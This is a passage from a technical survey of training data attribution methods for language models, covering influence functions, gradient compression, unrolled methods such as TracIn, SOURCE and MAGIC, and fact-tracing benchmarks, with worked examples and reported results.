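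In some sequences, almost all the influence came from a few tokens, and these sequences often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and usually left them out of their examples. They don't know whether such scores are errors in the method or real influence that is hard to interpret.

### Compressing the gradients

Query batching requires all the queries in advance. Adding a query later means computing the training gradients again. Saving the gradients would avoid this, but an uncompressed gradient has one number for every parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters would require storing 8 billion numbers per document.

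Random projection makes them much smaller. Let u and v be two gradients with p entries each, and let P be a matrix with d rows and p columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The compressed gradients Pu and Pv have only d entries each, and their dot product is

$$(Pu)\cdot(Pv) = u^{\top}(P^{\top}P)\,v$$

The expected value of PᵀP is the identity matrix, so the compressed dot product is correct on average. If u and v have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the typical error is 1/√d, however large p is. With d = 65,536 numbers per compressed gradient, that is about 0.004.

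This error is small for one document, but a search covers many documents. Among 365 million documents unrelated to a query, the largest similarity arising by chance would be about 0.025. A document with a smaller true similarity could easily rank below some of them.

The projection matrix would itself be impractically large, with about 520 trillion entries for 8 billion parameters and 65,536 outputs. But a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products gaᵀ, so we can project a and g separately with two small matrices and multiply the results. To compress the example layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers, these two matrices need about 1.3 million entries in total, compared with 275 billion for a single matrix that projects the layer's whole gradient.

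*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TRAK, an influential early method of this kind published in 2023. TRAK applies a random projection to each training gradient and estimates the curvature from the average outer product of the projected gradients, a matrix with d rows instead of p. It takes gradients of the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives rather than of the loss.

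LoGra uses the two-sided projection, and its directions need not be random. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) test a version that starts from principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. This version then applies a K-FAC estimate of the curvature to the compressed gradients and scales each result to length 1.

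### TrackStar and its index

Chang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in TrackStar. Each text z, whether a training document or a query, gets a vector φ(z):

$$\phi(z) = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}, \qquad u = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Here V is an estimate of each parameter's mean squared gradient, which the optimiser already calculates during training. Dividing each gradient by the square root of this estimate stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. TrackStar does this before applying the projection P because P mixes the parameters together, after which they can't be corrected individually.

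The matrix R is a curvature estimate computed from the compressed gradients. The influence formula places R⁻¹ between the query's gradient and the document's gradient. Multiplying each gradient by R^(−1/2) gives the same result, so every document's vector can be computed without knowing the query. Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from training documents and partly from queries of the kind they want to study. Factual queries, for example, may all follow the same sentence template. Including them in the estimate gives less weight to the directions they share, so documents that merely resemble the template score lower.

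The influence score is the dot product of the two vectors. Since both have length 1, it is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Normalizing the vectors prevents documents with very large gradients from appearing near the top for every query, but it also makes the score ignore gradient length. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction and one is ten times as long, the ordinary influence formula gives the longer one ten times the score, while TrackStar scores them equally. A high TrackStar score therefore means that a document's effect is specific to the query, but its leave-one-out effect may still be small.

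Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole pretraining corpus of 365 million documents, or 160 billion tokens. They stored 65,536 numbers per document, or about 150 per token. At two bytes per number, this index would take up about 48 terabytes.

Each new query then requires one gradient and its dot product with every stored vector, or about 24 trillion multiplications in all. Recomputing the training gradients would take nearly 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The index therefore soon saves computation if there are many queries. For a single batch of queries known in advance, using each training gradient once and then discarding it is simpler.

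*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source library whose main developers are at the research group EleutherAI. It can save gradients to disk and search them, with an approximate search for very large indexes, or it can score documents against fixed queries as it computes their gradients. Scoring documents this way needs little storage and no gradient compression. On a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could run EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion parameters and plain gradient dot products on models with up to 72 billion.

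They also compared the methods with retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned it 400 more times to measure the LDS for 50 queries. EK-FAC scored 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, both far from perfect. Randomness in the retraining can't be the main reason, because MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, scored 0.983 on the same test. Part of the gap between EK-FAC and TrackStar probably comes from compression, since TrackStar stored only 1,024 numbers for each weight matrix while EK-FAC used full gradients.

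### Whether better curvature estimates help

Influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate, so a more accurate curvature matrix might not improve the scores. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*. They used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and introduced K-FAC's approximations one at a time. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 networks to measure the LDS.

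More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much of the total drop in LDS came from each approximation in a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Approximation added | After 10 passes through the data | After 100 | After 1,000 |
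|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| K-FAC eigenvectors, refitted eigenvalues | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| K-FAC eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The approximation that causes the most error changes as the network trains. Early in training, most of the error comes from using the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Near convergence, this hardly matters, and treating the layers separately causes the most error. K-FAC's eigenvalues cause a substantial share of the error throughout training, which is a good reason to refit them.

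However, Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from refitting the eigenvalues in language models based on GPT-2, and used plain K-FAC to save a pass through the data. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and checked whether the top-ranked examples had a particular property, so their result doesn't directly conflict with that of Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to transformers. They also discarded directions with very low curvature, whereas people working with large models usually add damping instead.

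*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, which removes the errors EK-FAC makes by separating the layers and factorising their curvature. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with the same kind of recursion as LiSSA, but multiplies each step by the EK-FAC inverse. This roughly evens out the curvature, so ASTRA avoids LiSSA's slow convergence along directions of low curvature. It usually converges in fewer than 200 steps.

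ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of the tests, which covered regression, image classification and GPT-2, and it scored about 0.5 in many of them. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where averaging ASTRA's scores over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. However, ASTRA needs a separate recursion for each query, often with hundreds of steps. This adds little computation if each query already requires its own pass through the corpus, but it removes much of EK-FAC's advantage when hundreds of queries share one pass.

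In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues traced the improvement to low-curvature directions. When they restricted the scores to directions above a certain curvature, the LDS fell substantially. LiSSA reaches the low-curvature directions last, and heavy damping suppresses them. Some compression methods may discard them too, especially those based on principal components, since the directions in which gradients vary most tend to have high curvature.

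### Alternatives to inverting the curvature

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse with sampling. The method makes many small random changes to the trained parameters, favouring changes that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on each training example and each query. If the losses on a document and a query tend to rise and fall together, the document gets a positive score. The score is the covariance of the two losses:

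$$\text{score}(z,q) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big)$$

Near a minimum, the sampled parameters vary more along directions of low curvature. Their covariance matrix is about H⁻¹/n, so the covariance of the losses is close to the ordinary influence score. In the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the sampled predictions have mean 4 and variance ¼. For the test value 2, the training value 1 has a score of 1.53 and the training value 10 has a score of −2.97, while the influence formula gives 1.5 and −3. The extra 0.03 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the influence formula ignores.

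The Bayesian influence function method samples parameters by continuing training with added noise and a pull towards the original parameters. For each sample, it computes the loss on every document and query, but it needs no gradients for individual documents. It works with any differentiable architecture, including attention layers, and can score every pair of document and query tokens at once, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate calculation for each query token. But the samples may not represent the intended distribution well, and there is no established way to choose the strength of the pull or the amount of noise, both of which affect what the score means. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* list about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters as the method's current limits.

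DABGO, the method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimates influence in reverse, by measuring how training on the output changes the model's loss on the training documents. It trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. Documents whose loss differs most between the two copies rank highest.

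The influence formula is symmetric, so moving the parameters along the query gradient multiplied by an inverse curvature matrix changes the loss on each document in proportion to its influence score. DABGO does this using only the diagonal of the matrix. It needs no gradients for the training documents, but it must compute the loss on the whole corpus twice for every query, and this work can't be shared between queries. It also ranks documents by the absolute difference in loss, so the ranking doesn't separate helpful documents from harmful ones.

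The main test measured how much the probability of the output changed, in either direction, after one training step on each method's top documents. For a small model trained on Wikipedia, a step on the top ten documents changed it by 78% with DABGO, 57% with BM25 and 9% with TrackStar, whose documents did no better than random ones. This test favors DABGO because it measures nearly the same thing as DABGO does. TrackStar also ran without queries in its curvature estimate. A more independent check was to remove each method's top documents for four outputs of a model trained on literary texts, then retrain the model. Removing DABGO's documents raised the loss most, which is encouraging, but four outputs is a very small sample.

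Once trained, AirRep doesn't need gradients. Sun and colleagues started with an ordinary text-embedding model with 30 million parameters and trained it to predict the results of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters separately on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, and recorded its loss on other examples. AirRep was then trained to give higher scores to the subsets that had lowered the loss more. It represents each text with 384 numbers, and a text's influence on a query depends on the dot product of their embeddings.

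AirRep had an average LDS of 0.262 on four fine-tuning datasets that it had not been trained on. LoGra scored 0.185 with 48 times as much storage, and the original embedding model scored 0.077. Part of AirRep's gain comes from giving more weight to the examples in a group that are most closely related to the query, whereas LoGra adds up the scores of all the examples. Without this weighting, AirRep scored 0.198, only slightly better than LoGra, so its advantage may be much smaller for ranking individual documents.

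Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times faster than LoGra, but training it requires fine-tuning runs that take a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues calculate that a smaller version, trained from scratch for a single task, would match LoGra's total computation, including training, at about 475,000 examples. With 24 hours on one A100 GPU, it could process more than 100 million examples, while LoGra could process about 2 million.

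AirRep's embeddings do not depend on the model under investigation. Sun and colleagues used the same embeddings for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they did about as well as the best gradient-based methods. Reusing them saves computation, but two models trained on the same data in different orders would get identical scores. AirRep estimates what a typical model would learn from a document, so it can't detect anything unusual about what a particular model learned.

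## Following the effect of an example through the training run

An influence function uses only the parameters at the end of training, so it gives two copies of a document the same score even if the model saw one at the start of the run and the other near the end. Their real effects can differ, because the first copy may have changed the parameters more if the learning rate was high at the time, and later training could then reinforce or overwrite what the model learned from it. To account for this, we have to follow the effect of an example from the step where the model saw it to the end of the run.

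### Two steps of gradient descent

Suppose the prediction in the four-number model starts at 0 and each step uses all four values, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the prediction halfway from its current value to their mean of 4. The first step takes it to 2 and the second to 3, where training stops.

In the first step, the 10 raises the prediction by 0.5 × 10/4 = 1.25. If we leave the 10 out of only that step, the prediction after that step is 0.75 instead of 2. The second step moves the prediction halfway to 4, so it ends at 2.375 instead of 3, and the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.625.

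| 10 left out of | After step 1 | After step 2 | Shift in final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0.75 | 2.375 | −0.625 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Both steps | 0.75 | 1.22 | −1.78 |

The 10 pulls harder in the first step than in the second, but the first pull has less effect on the final result because the second step undoes half of it.

The factor of ½ is 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature. With many parameters, each later step k multiplies the effect by the matrix I − ηₖHₖ, where Hₖ is the Hessian on that step's batch. If z was in the batch of b examples at step t, removing it from that step changes the final loss on a query q by approximately

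$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Unrolling estimates the effect of removing z from the whole run by adding up the terms for every step that used z. The effect of a step fades quickly along directions of high curvature and persists along flat ones. For the 10, the two shifts add up to −1.625, which is slightly smaller in magnitude than the true shift of −1.78. The estimate falls short because it uses gradients from the original run. Without the 10 in the first step, the prediction is lower at the second step, where the 10 would have pulled the prediction up more.

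The product in the middle is the difficult part because it involves the parameters at every later step. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle this product.

### TracIn

TracIn leaves out the product. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) start from a run in which each step uses a single example, and credit that example with the resulting fall in the query loss. The credits add up exactly to the total fall over the run. For a small step, the credit is about the learning rate times the dot product of the loss gradients for the example and the query, as in the simpler version of In-Run Data Shapley.

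Computing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})$$

Computing the score from k checkpoints takes k gradients for the query and k for each training example, but no curvature information. The formula assumes that the model sees every example once between checkpoints. In pretraining, a document often appears only once in the whole run, so its score describes what would have happened if the model had trained on it at every checkpoint, regardless of when it actually appeared.

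Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate credits and the real change in loss at each step for a small MNIST network. This supports the small-step approximation but doesn't test the leave-one-out effect, which TracIn wasn't designed to estimate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and divides up the change in loss over time. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contain near-copies, whose leave-one-out effects can be close to zero.

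The two quantities can even have opposite signs. Suppose the query in the two-step run is the test value 2. The first step moves the prediction from 0 to 2, and TracIn gives the 10 a credit of 2.5 for it, the largest of the four. At the second step the prediction is exactly 2, so the query gradient is zero and no example gets credit or blame. TracIn therefore rates the 10 as the most helpful value. But the 10 was harmful, because the run ends at 3 with a loss of 0.5, and without the 10 it would have ended at 1.22 with a loss of 0.31.

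### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keep the product but replace its factors with averages. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate, the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. Over K steps, a segment multiplies any earlier effect by

$$S = (I-\eta H)^{K} \approx \exp(-\eta K H)$$

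The use of an example with average gradient g during the segment adds a new effect,

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\,\big(I-\exp(-\eta K H)\big)\,H^{-1} g$$

With three segments, the total shift from removing the example is r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁. Multiplying this by the query gradient gives the score.

Suppose a segment has K = 100 steps with a learning rate of η = 0.1. Along a direction with curvature 1, the segment erases almost all earlier effects, and the new effect is the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the influence formula. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, the segment preserves 90% of earlier effects, and the new effect is 9.5 times the gradient. The undamped influence formula would give 100 times the gradient because it assumes training has converged. Adding a damping of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 to the formula gives 9.1, close to SOURCE's 9.5. The learning rate and number of steps can therefore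 be used to choose the damping, which people otherwise tune by hand.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature at each checkpoint with EK-FAC. SOURCE therefore takes six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC, or three times as much if the parameters are averaged within each segment. SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, so it doesn't need a record of when each example appeared, but it also can't distinguish an example at the start of a segment from one at the end.

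The experiments with SOURCE used models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on regression, image, text classification and language modelling tasks. Influence functions lagged furthest behind the other methods when training was far from finished. On networks trained for three passes through data with many wrong labels or targets, they scored lower than TracIn, and SOURCE scored higher than both. When only one example was removed, however, the correlation dropped sharply for every method, probably because of run-to-run noise.

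### How the order of the data matters

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* follows individual steps instead of segments. Its target is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, the change in the final loss when one example is missing from one particular step and the rest of the run uses the same batches. The paper approximates each batch's Hessian by the sum of the outer products of its examples' gradients. Every example then gets a vector e, computed backwards from the last step:

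$$e(z) = \eta_t\Big[\,g(z) - \sum_{z'\ \text{later}} \big(g(z')^{\top} g(z)\big)\,e(z')\Big]$$

g(z) is the gradient of z at step t, when the model trained on it, and g(z′) is the gradient of a later example at its own step. The score is the dot product of e(z) with the query gradient at the end of training, so the queries don't have to be known in advance. When Pythia-410M, a small language model, was trained on 1% of the Pile, the compressed vectors took up 171 gigabytes, about as much as LoGra's. Computing them was 16 times as fast, because the gradients had already been saved during training.

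Order matters because of the subtraction in the formula. Suppose an early document explains quantum computing. If many later documents have similar gradients, each of them reduces the early document's influence, since the model would have learned the material from them anyway. The early document keeps more of its influence if few later ones cover the subject.

In the Pythia run, influence on the final model was very high briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose steadily towards the end, even after dividing by the learning rate. The earliest gradients are so large that their effects survive the later shrinking. Examples from the long middle stretch have smaller gradients and are still followed by much similar data. This can keep even an exact match from ranking first. When GPT-2 made three passes through a set of Wikipedia text and the query was a copy of a training passage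 about a military video game, the top-ranked passage after the first pass was about war history. The copy ranked first only after the second pass.

Influence can also change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the training example for a dog helped it with a sparrow. Later, when it had to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made it worse on the sparrow. Retraining without the dog showed the same pattern, and removing an example for a short period had the most effect when its estimated influence peaked. In language models, they found similarly abrupt changes in the influence between tokens such as delimiters, at points where the models were known to enter a new stage of learning.

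The effect of a text's difficulty also depends on when the model trains on it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that in the middle of pretraining, difficult texts do the most to move a model towards its final parameters. This doesn't fit the common view that training data should become steadily harder.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the whole product exactly by differentiating backwards through the actual run. For plain gradient descent, the calculation starts with the query gradient at the end, v_T = ∇L(q, θ_T), and repeats two operations for each step from the last to the first:

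$$\text{score}_t(z) = \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,v_{t+1}^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t), \qquad v_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,v_{t+1}$$

The vector v_{t+1} describes how the final loss on the query would respond to a change in the parameters just after step t. TracIn misjudged the 10 because it uses the query gradient at that point instead. In the two-step run, we calculate v backward from the end of training. It starts at 1, which gives the 10 a score of −1 at the second step, then shrinks to ½, which gives a score of −0.625 at the first. The total of −1.625 correctly marks the 10 as harmful but overstates the effect because it treats the query loss as linear. For Adam, the same recursion runs over both the parameters and the optimiser's running averages.

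Going backwards requires the parameters from every step. Saving them all would take too much storage, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few checkpoints and reruns short stretches of training to rebuild the rest. The number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

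When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter on about 300,000 instruction examples, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the losses. Its accuracy fell as more data were removed, because a linear approximation is less accurate for large changes.

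These results depend on retraining with the same initial parameters and the same batches. Setting an example's loss weight to zero removes it without moving any other example to a different batch. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that this is the right comparison for someone asking about one specific model. Predicting what a new run would typically produce requires repeating the calculation for several seeds.

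Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, but standard training often doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom changed Adam slightly to achieve this. One can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

For a few queries on a model that is quick to train, MAGIC is accurate and can be the fastest method. It took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU for one CIFAR-10 image, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Most of their time went to preparation that they can reuse for later queries, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage when there are many queries. For a large pretrained model, even one query would take several times as much computation as pretraining.

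Differentiation is linear, however, so one backward calculation can handle any weighted sum of queries, such as the average loss on a test set. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in this way to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance on a new task. Recovering separate scores for many queries from a few combined calculations is harder. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tried this for 500 queries on a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters. The LDS was 0.995 with 500 backward calculations, one for each query, but fell to 0.55 with 100 and 0.39 with 50.

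### Where unrolled estimates go wrong

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) started from the backward vectors e and measured the errors of faster unrolling methods. They distinguish three sources of error: the formula may not match how the model was trained, it relies on a linear approximation, and computers round numbers and don't always repeat a calculation exactly. The third source caused only small errors.

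The most important mismatch is the optimiser. Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, but people usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses both to compute the next step. Removing an example also changes these averages, which affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derive a formula, AdamW-influence, that tracks the parameters and both averages. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as the formula for plain gradient descent.

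The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects of removing an example from a single step. All the models were trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
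| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every setting, but the correlations were still low at high learning rates. The Llama model was trained for only 64 steps (512 examples in batches of 8), and even over such a short run the correlation was 0.276 at the highest rate. Correlations were higher at the lowest rates partly because the model changed less.

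Errors also build up over the steps that remain after the removal. Near the end of the MNIST runs, when few steps remained, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend looking only a few steps ahead when using the scores to choose training data. On MNIST, looking ahead 5 steps worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. They also derive an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on MNIST, so it could help flag unreliable scores.

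Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. They may overstate its share, because their measurement also includes the error from approximating the Hessian with outer products. MAGIC also uses a straight-line approximation, but with the exact Hessian and a smoother training procedure, and its predictions for small removals are nearly perfect. Their analysis did not include MAGIC.

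### From pretraining to a fine-tuned answer

The order of whole training stages also matters. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on two datasets, one after the other, then trained it to identify which stage a name came from. The model was correct for 79.8% of the names held out from this last training step, so it had retained information about the order of the stages.

Attributing a fine-tuned model's answer to its pretraining data requires estimating how much of pretraining survives fine-tuning. SOURCE does this directly if each stage is a segment, since a pretraining example's effect is then r₁ at the end of pretraining and S₂r₁ after fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained first on several kinds of image, such as digits rotated by different angles, and then on another kind. SOURCE predicted the effects of removing first-stage data better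 than influence functions and TRAK, which required merging the two stages into one dataset.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, link the stages with an assumption instead. They treat fine-tuning as if its loss included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters θᵖ:

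$$\theta^{f} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_f(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{p}\rVert^2$$

Removing a pretraining document z shifts θᵖ, and the penalty pulls the fine-tuned parameters θᶠ along. The score for a query is then

$$\nabla L(q,\theta^{f})^{\top}\,(H_f+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_p^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{p})$$

where H_p and H_f are the Hessians of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses. With a single parameter, the fraction of the pretraining shift that survives is α/(h + α), where h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If α is 1 and h is 3, a quarter of the shift survives. As in SOURCE, less survives where the curvature is high.

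Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether the assumption was reasonable for two pairs of models. The fine-tuned weights had moved by at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. Adding the penalty would have increased the fine-tuning loss by 0.018 for one pair, from a final loss of 1.61, and by 0.005 for the other, from 0.82. These results show that the fine-tuned models stayed close to the pretrained ones, but not that a change in the pretrained weights would carry over in the way the penalty implies. Testing that would require pretraining again without some documents and then repeating the fine-tuning.

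The practical evidence is modest. Bao and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters about various facts, then searched for sentences stating those facts. The two-stage formula did better in this search than an influence function computed from the fine-tuned model alone, but only with very light damping. With a heavier damping of 10⁻⁴, the two performed similarly. They also asked dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned model, where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that people in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The article is clearly relevant, but the method had first narrowed the search to texts with a similar meaning, so its relevance is weak evidence that it influenced the answer.

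## Tests in which the responsible examples are known

Checking an attribution method against retraining takes many training runs, and the result can depend heavily on chance. Researchers can also test a method by controlling where a model could have learned something. They plant facts that appear nowhere else in the training data, or train one model with a certain kind of text and another without it, and then check whether the method finds the planted facts or the added text. However, removing a document that states a fact doesn't always change the model's answer, so a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

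### Fact tracing

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples from which a model learned a particular fact. The researchers looked for facts that a pretrained model could not produce and fine-tuned it on sentences stating those facts, with a name masked in each for the model to fill in. If the model later gave the right name, it had presumably learned it from those sentences. Their benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, has about 1.56 million masked examples and 31,479 queries. On average, 83 of the examples state the fact in a query.

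One test compared TracIn-style gradient similarity, the similarity of the model's internal representations, and BM25. To save computation, each method ranked only a small set of candidate sentences that always included the correct ones. BM25 found the correct sentences more reliably than the other two methods, although it doesn't use the model.

Akyürek and colleagues saw two reasons why this comparison might be unfair. The model may have nearly learned some of the facts in pretraining, which would leave little to learn in fine-tuning and little signal in the gradients, a problem they call saturation. The queries also shared many words with the correct sentences, which helps BM25. A second benchmark, FTRACE-SYNTH, avoids both problems by using 5,000 made-up entities, each written in four ways, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". The methods that use the model came much closer to BM25 on this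 benchmark, especially when the wording of the facts varied.

Chang and colleagues moved the task to pretraining, using TrackStar to search all 365 million documents in the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model. They asked 5,415 factual questions and had another model judge whether the retrieved documents stated the answers. BM25 put at least one such document in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always correct and ½ if the first correct result is always second, was 0.687 for BM25 and 0.338 for TrackStar.

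TrackStar did better than BM25, reversing the earlier order, when the researchers measured the documents' effect on the model. They trained the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved document and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's top ten documents raised it by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, those retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability by 0.90%, while sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%. Those labels were produced automatically, so some are wrong.

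The extra step measures the effect of adding another copy of a document at the end of training, which can differ from the effect of removing the original. If the model learned a fact from a document early on, another copy may add nothing. Using gradients was not enough to do well on this test, which might seem to favour gradient methods because a small training step changes the query loss by roughly the dot product of the document and query gradients. The documents with the highest plain dot products raised the probability by only 0.04%.

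Many of the documents TrackStar retrieved were related to the answer without stating it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top document was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other documents supplied one step of an inference, such as that a person was born in Amsterdam when the question was about their native language. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics that was the top result for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

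TrackStar found more documents that stated the fact with larger models and longer training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on such documents. They also traced the model's wrong answers and found supporting documents for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were reasonable alternatives. For instance, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "actor", while the benchmark's was "comedian".

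### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

FTRACE-TREX and the test on pretraining data differ in their facts, wording and number of documents per fact, so it is hard to tell why a method fails. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which can vary these properties separately. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented facts.

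The first kind defines a function that always returns the same value. A model might learn from tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets that the made-up function f2 returns the made-up value v2 for every number. The query is "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 uses that phrasing or that number. The second kind is a sorting rule, for example that luggage with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and other luggage goes to the Cedar queue. The queries use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

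In the main experiments, the model learned 50 facts, each from 1 to 50 documents. For a fact with N documents, the researchers measured recall, the fraction of those documents that appeared among a method's N highest-ranked documents. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.02.

For the functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. Much of TRAK's decline came from compressing the gradients. With 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. Every run lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model saw a document 200 times if it was the fact's only source but 4 times if there were 50. The decline therefore can't be attributed to the number of documents per fact alone.

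The researchers then added distractors, one-line documents that copied the form of the query and ended with the correct value but described a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25's recall stayed between 0.89 and 1.00, because the function's name was a rare word that appeared only in the query and the correct documents.

### Why confident tokens disappear

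The usual next-token loss, called cross-entropy, gives little weight to tokens that the model has learned well. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which compares the correct token with everything else the model might have predicted. Their gradients are

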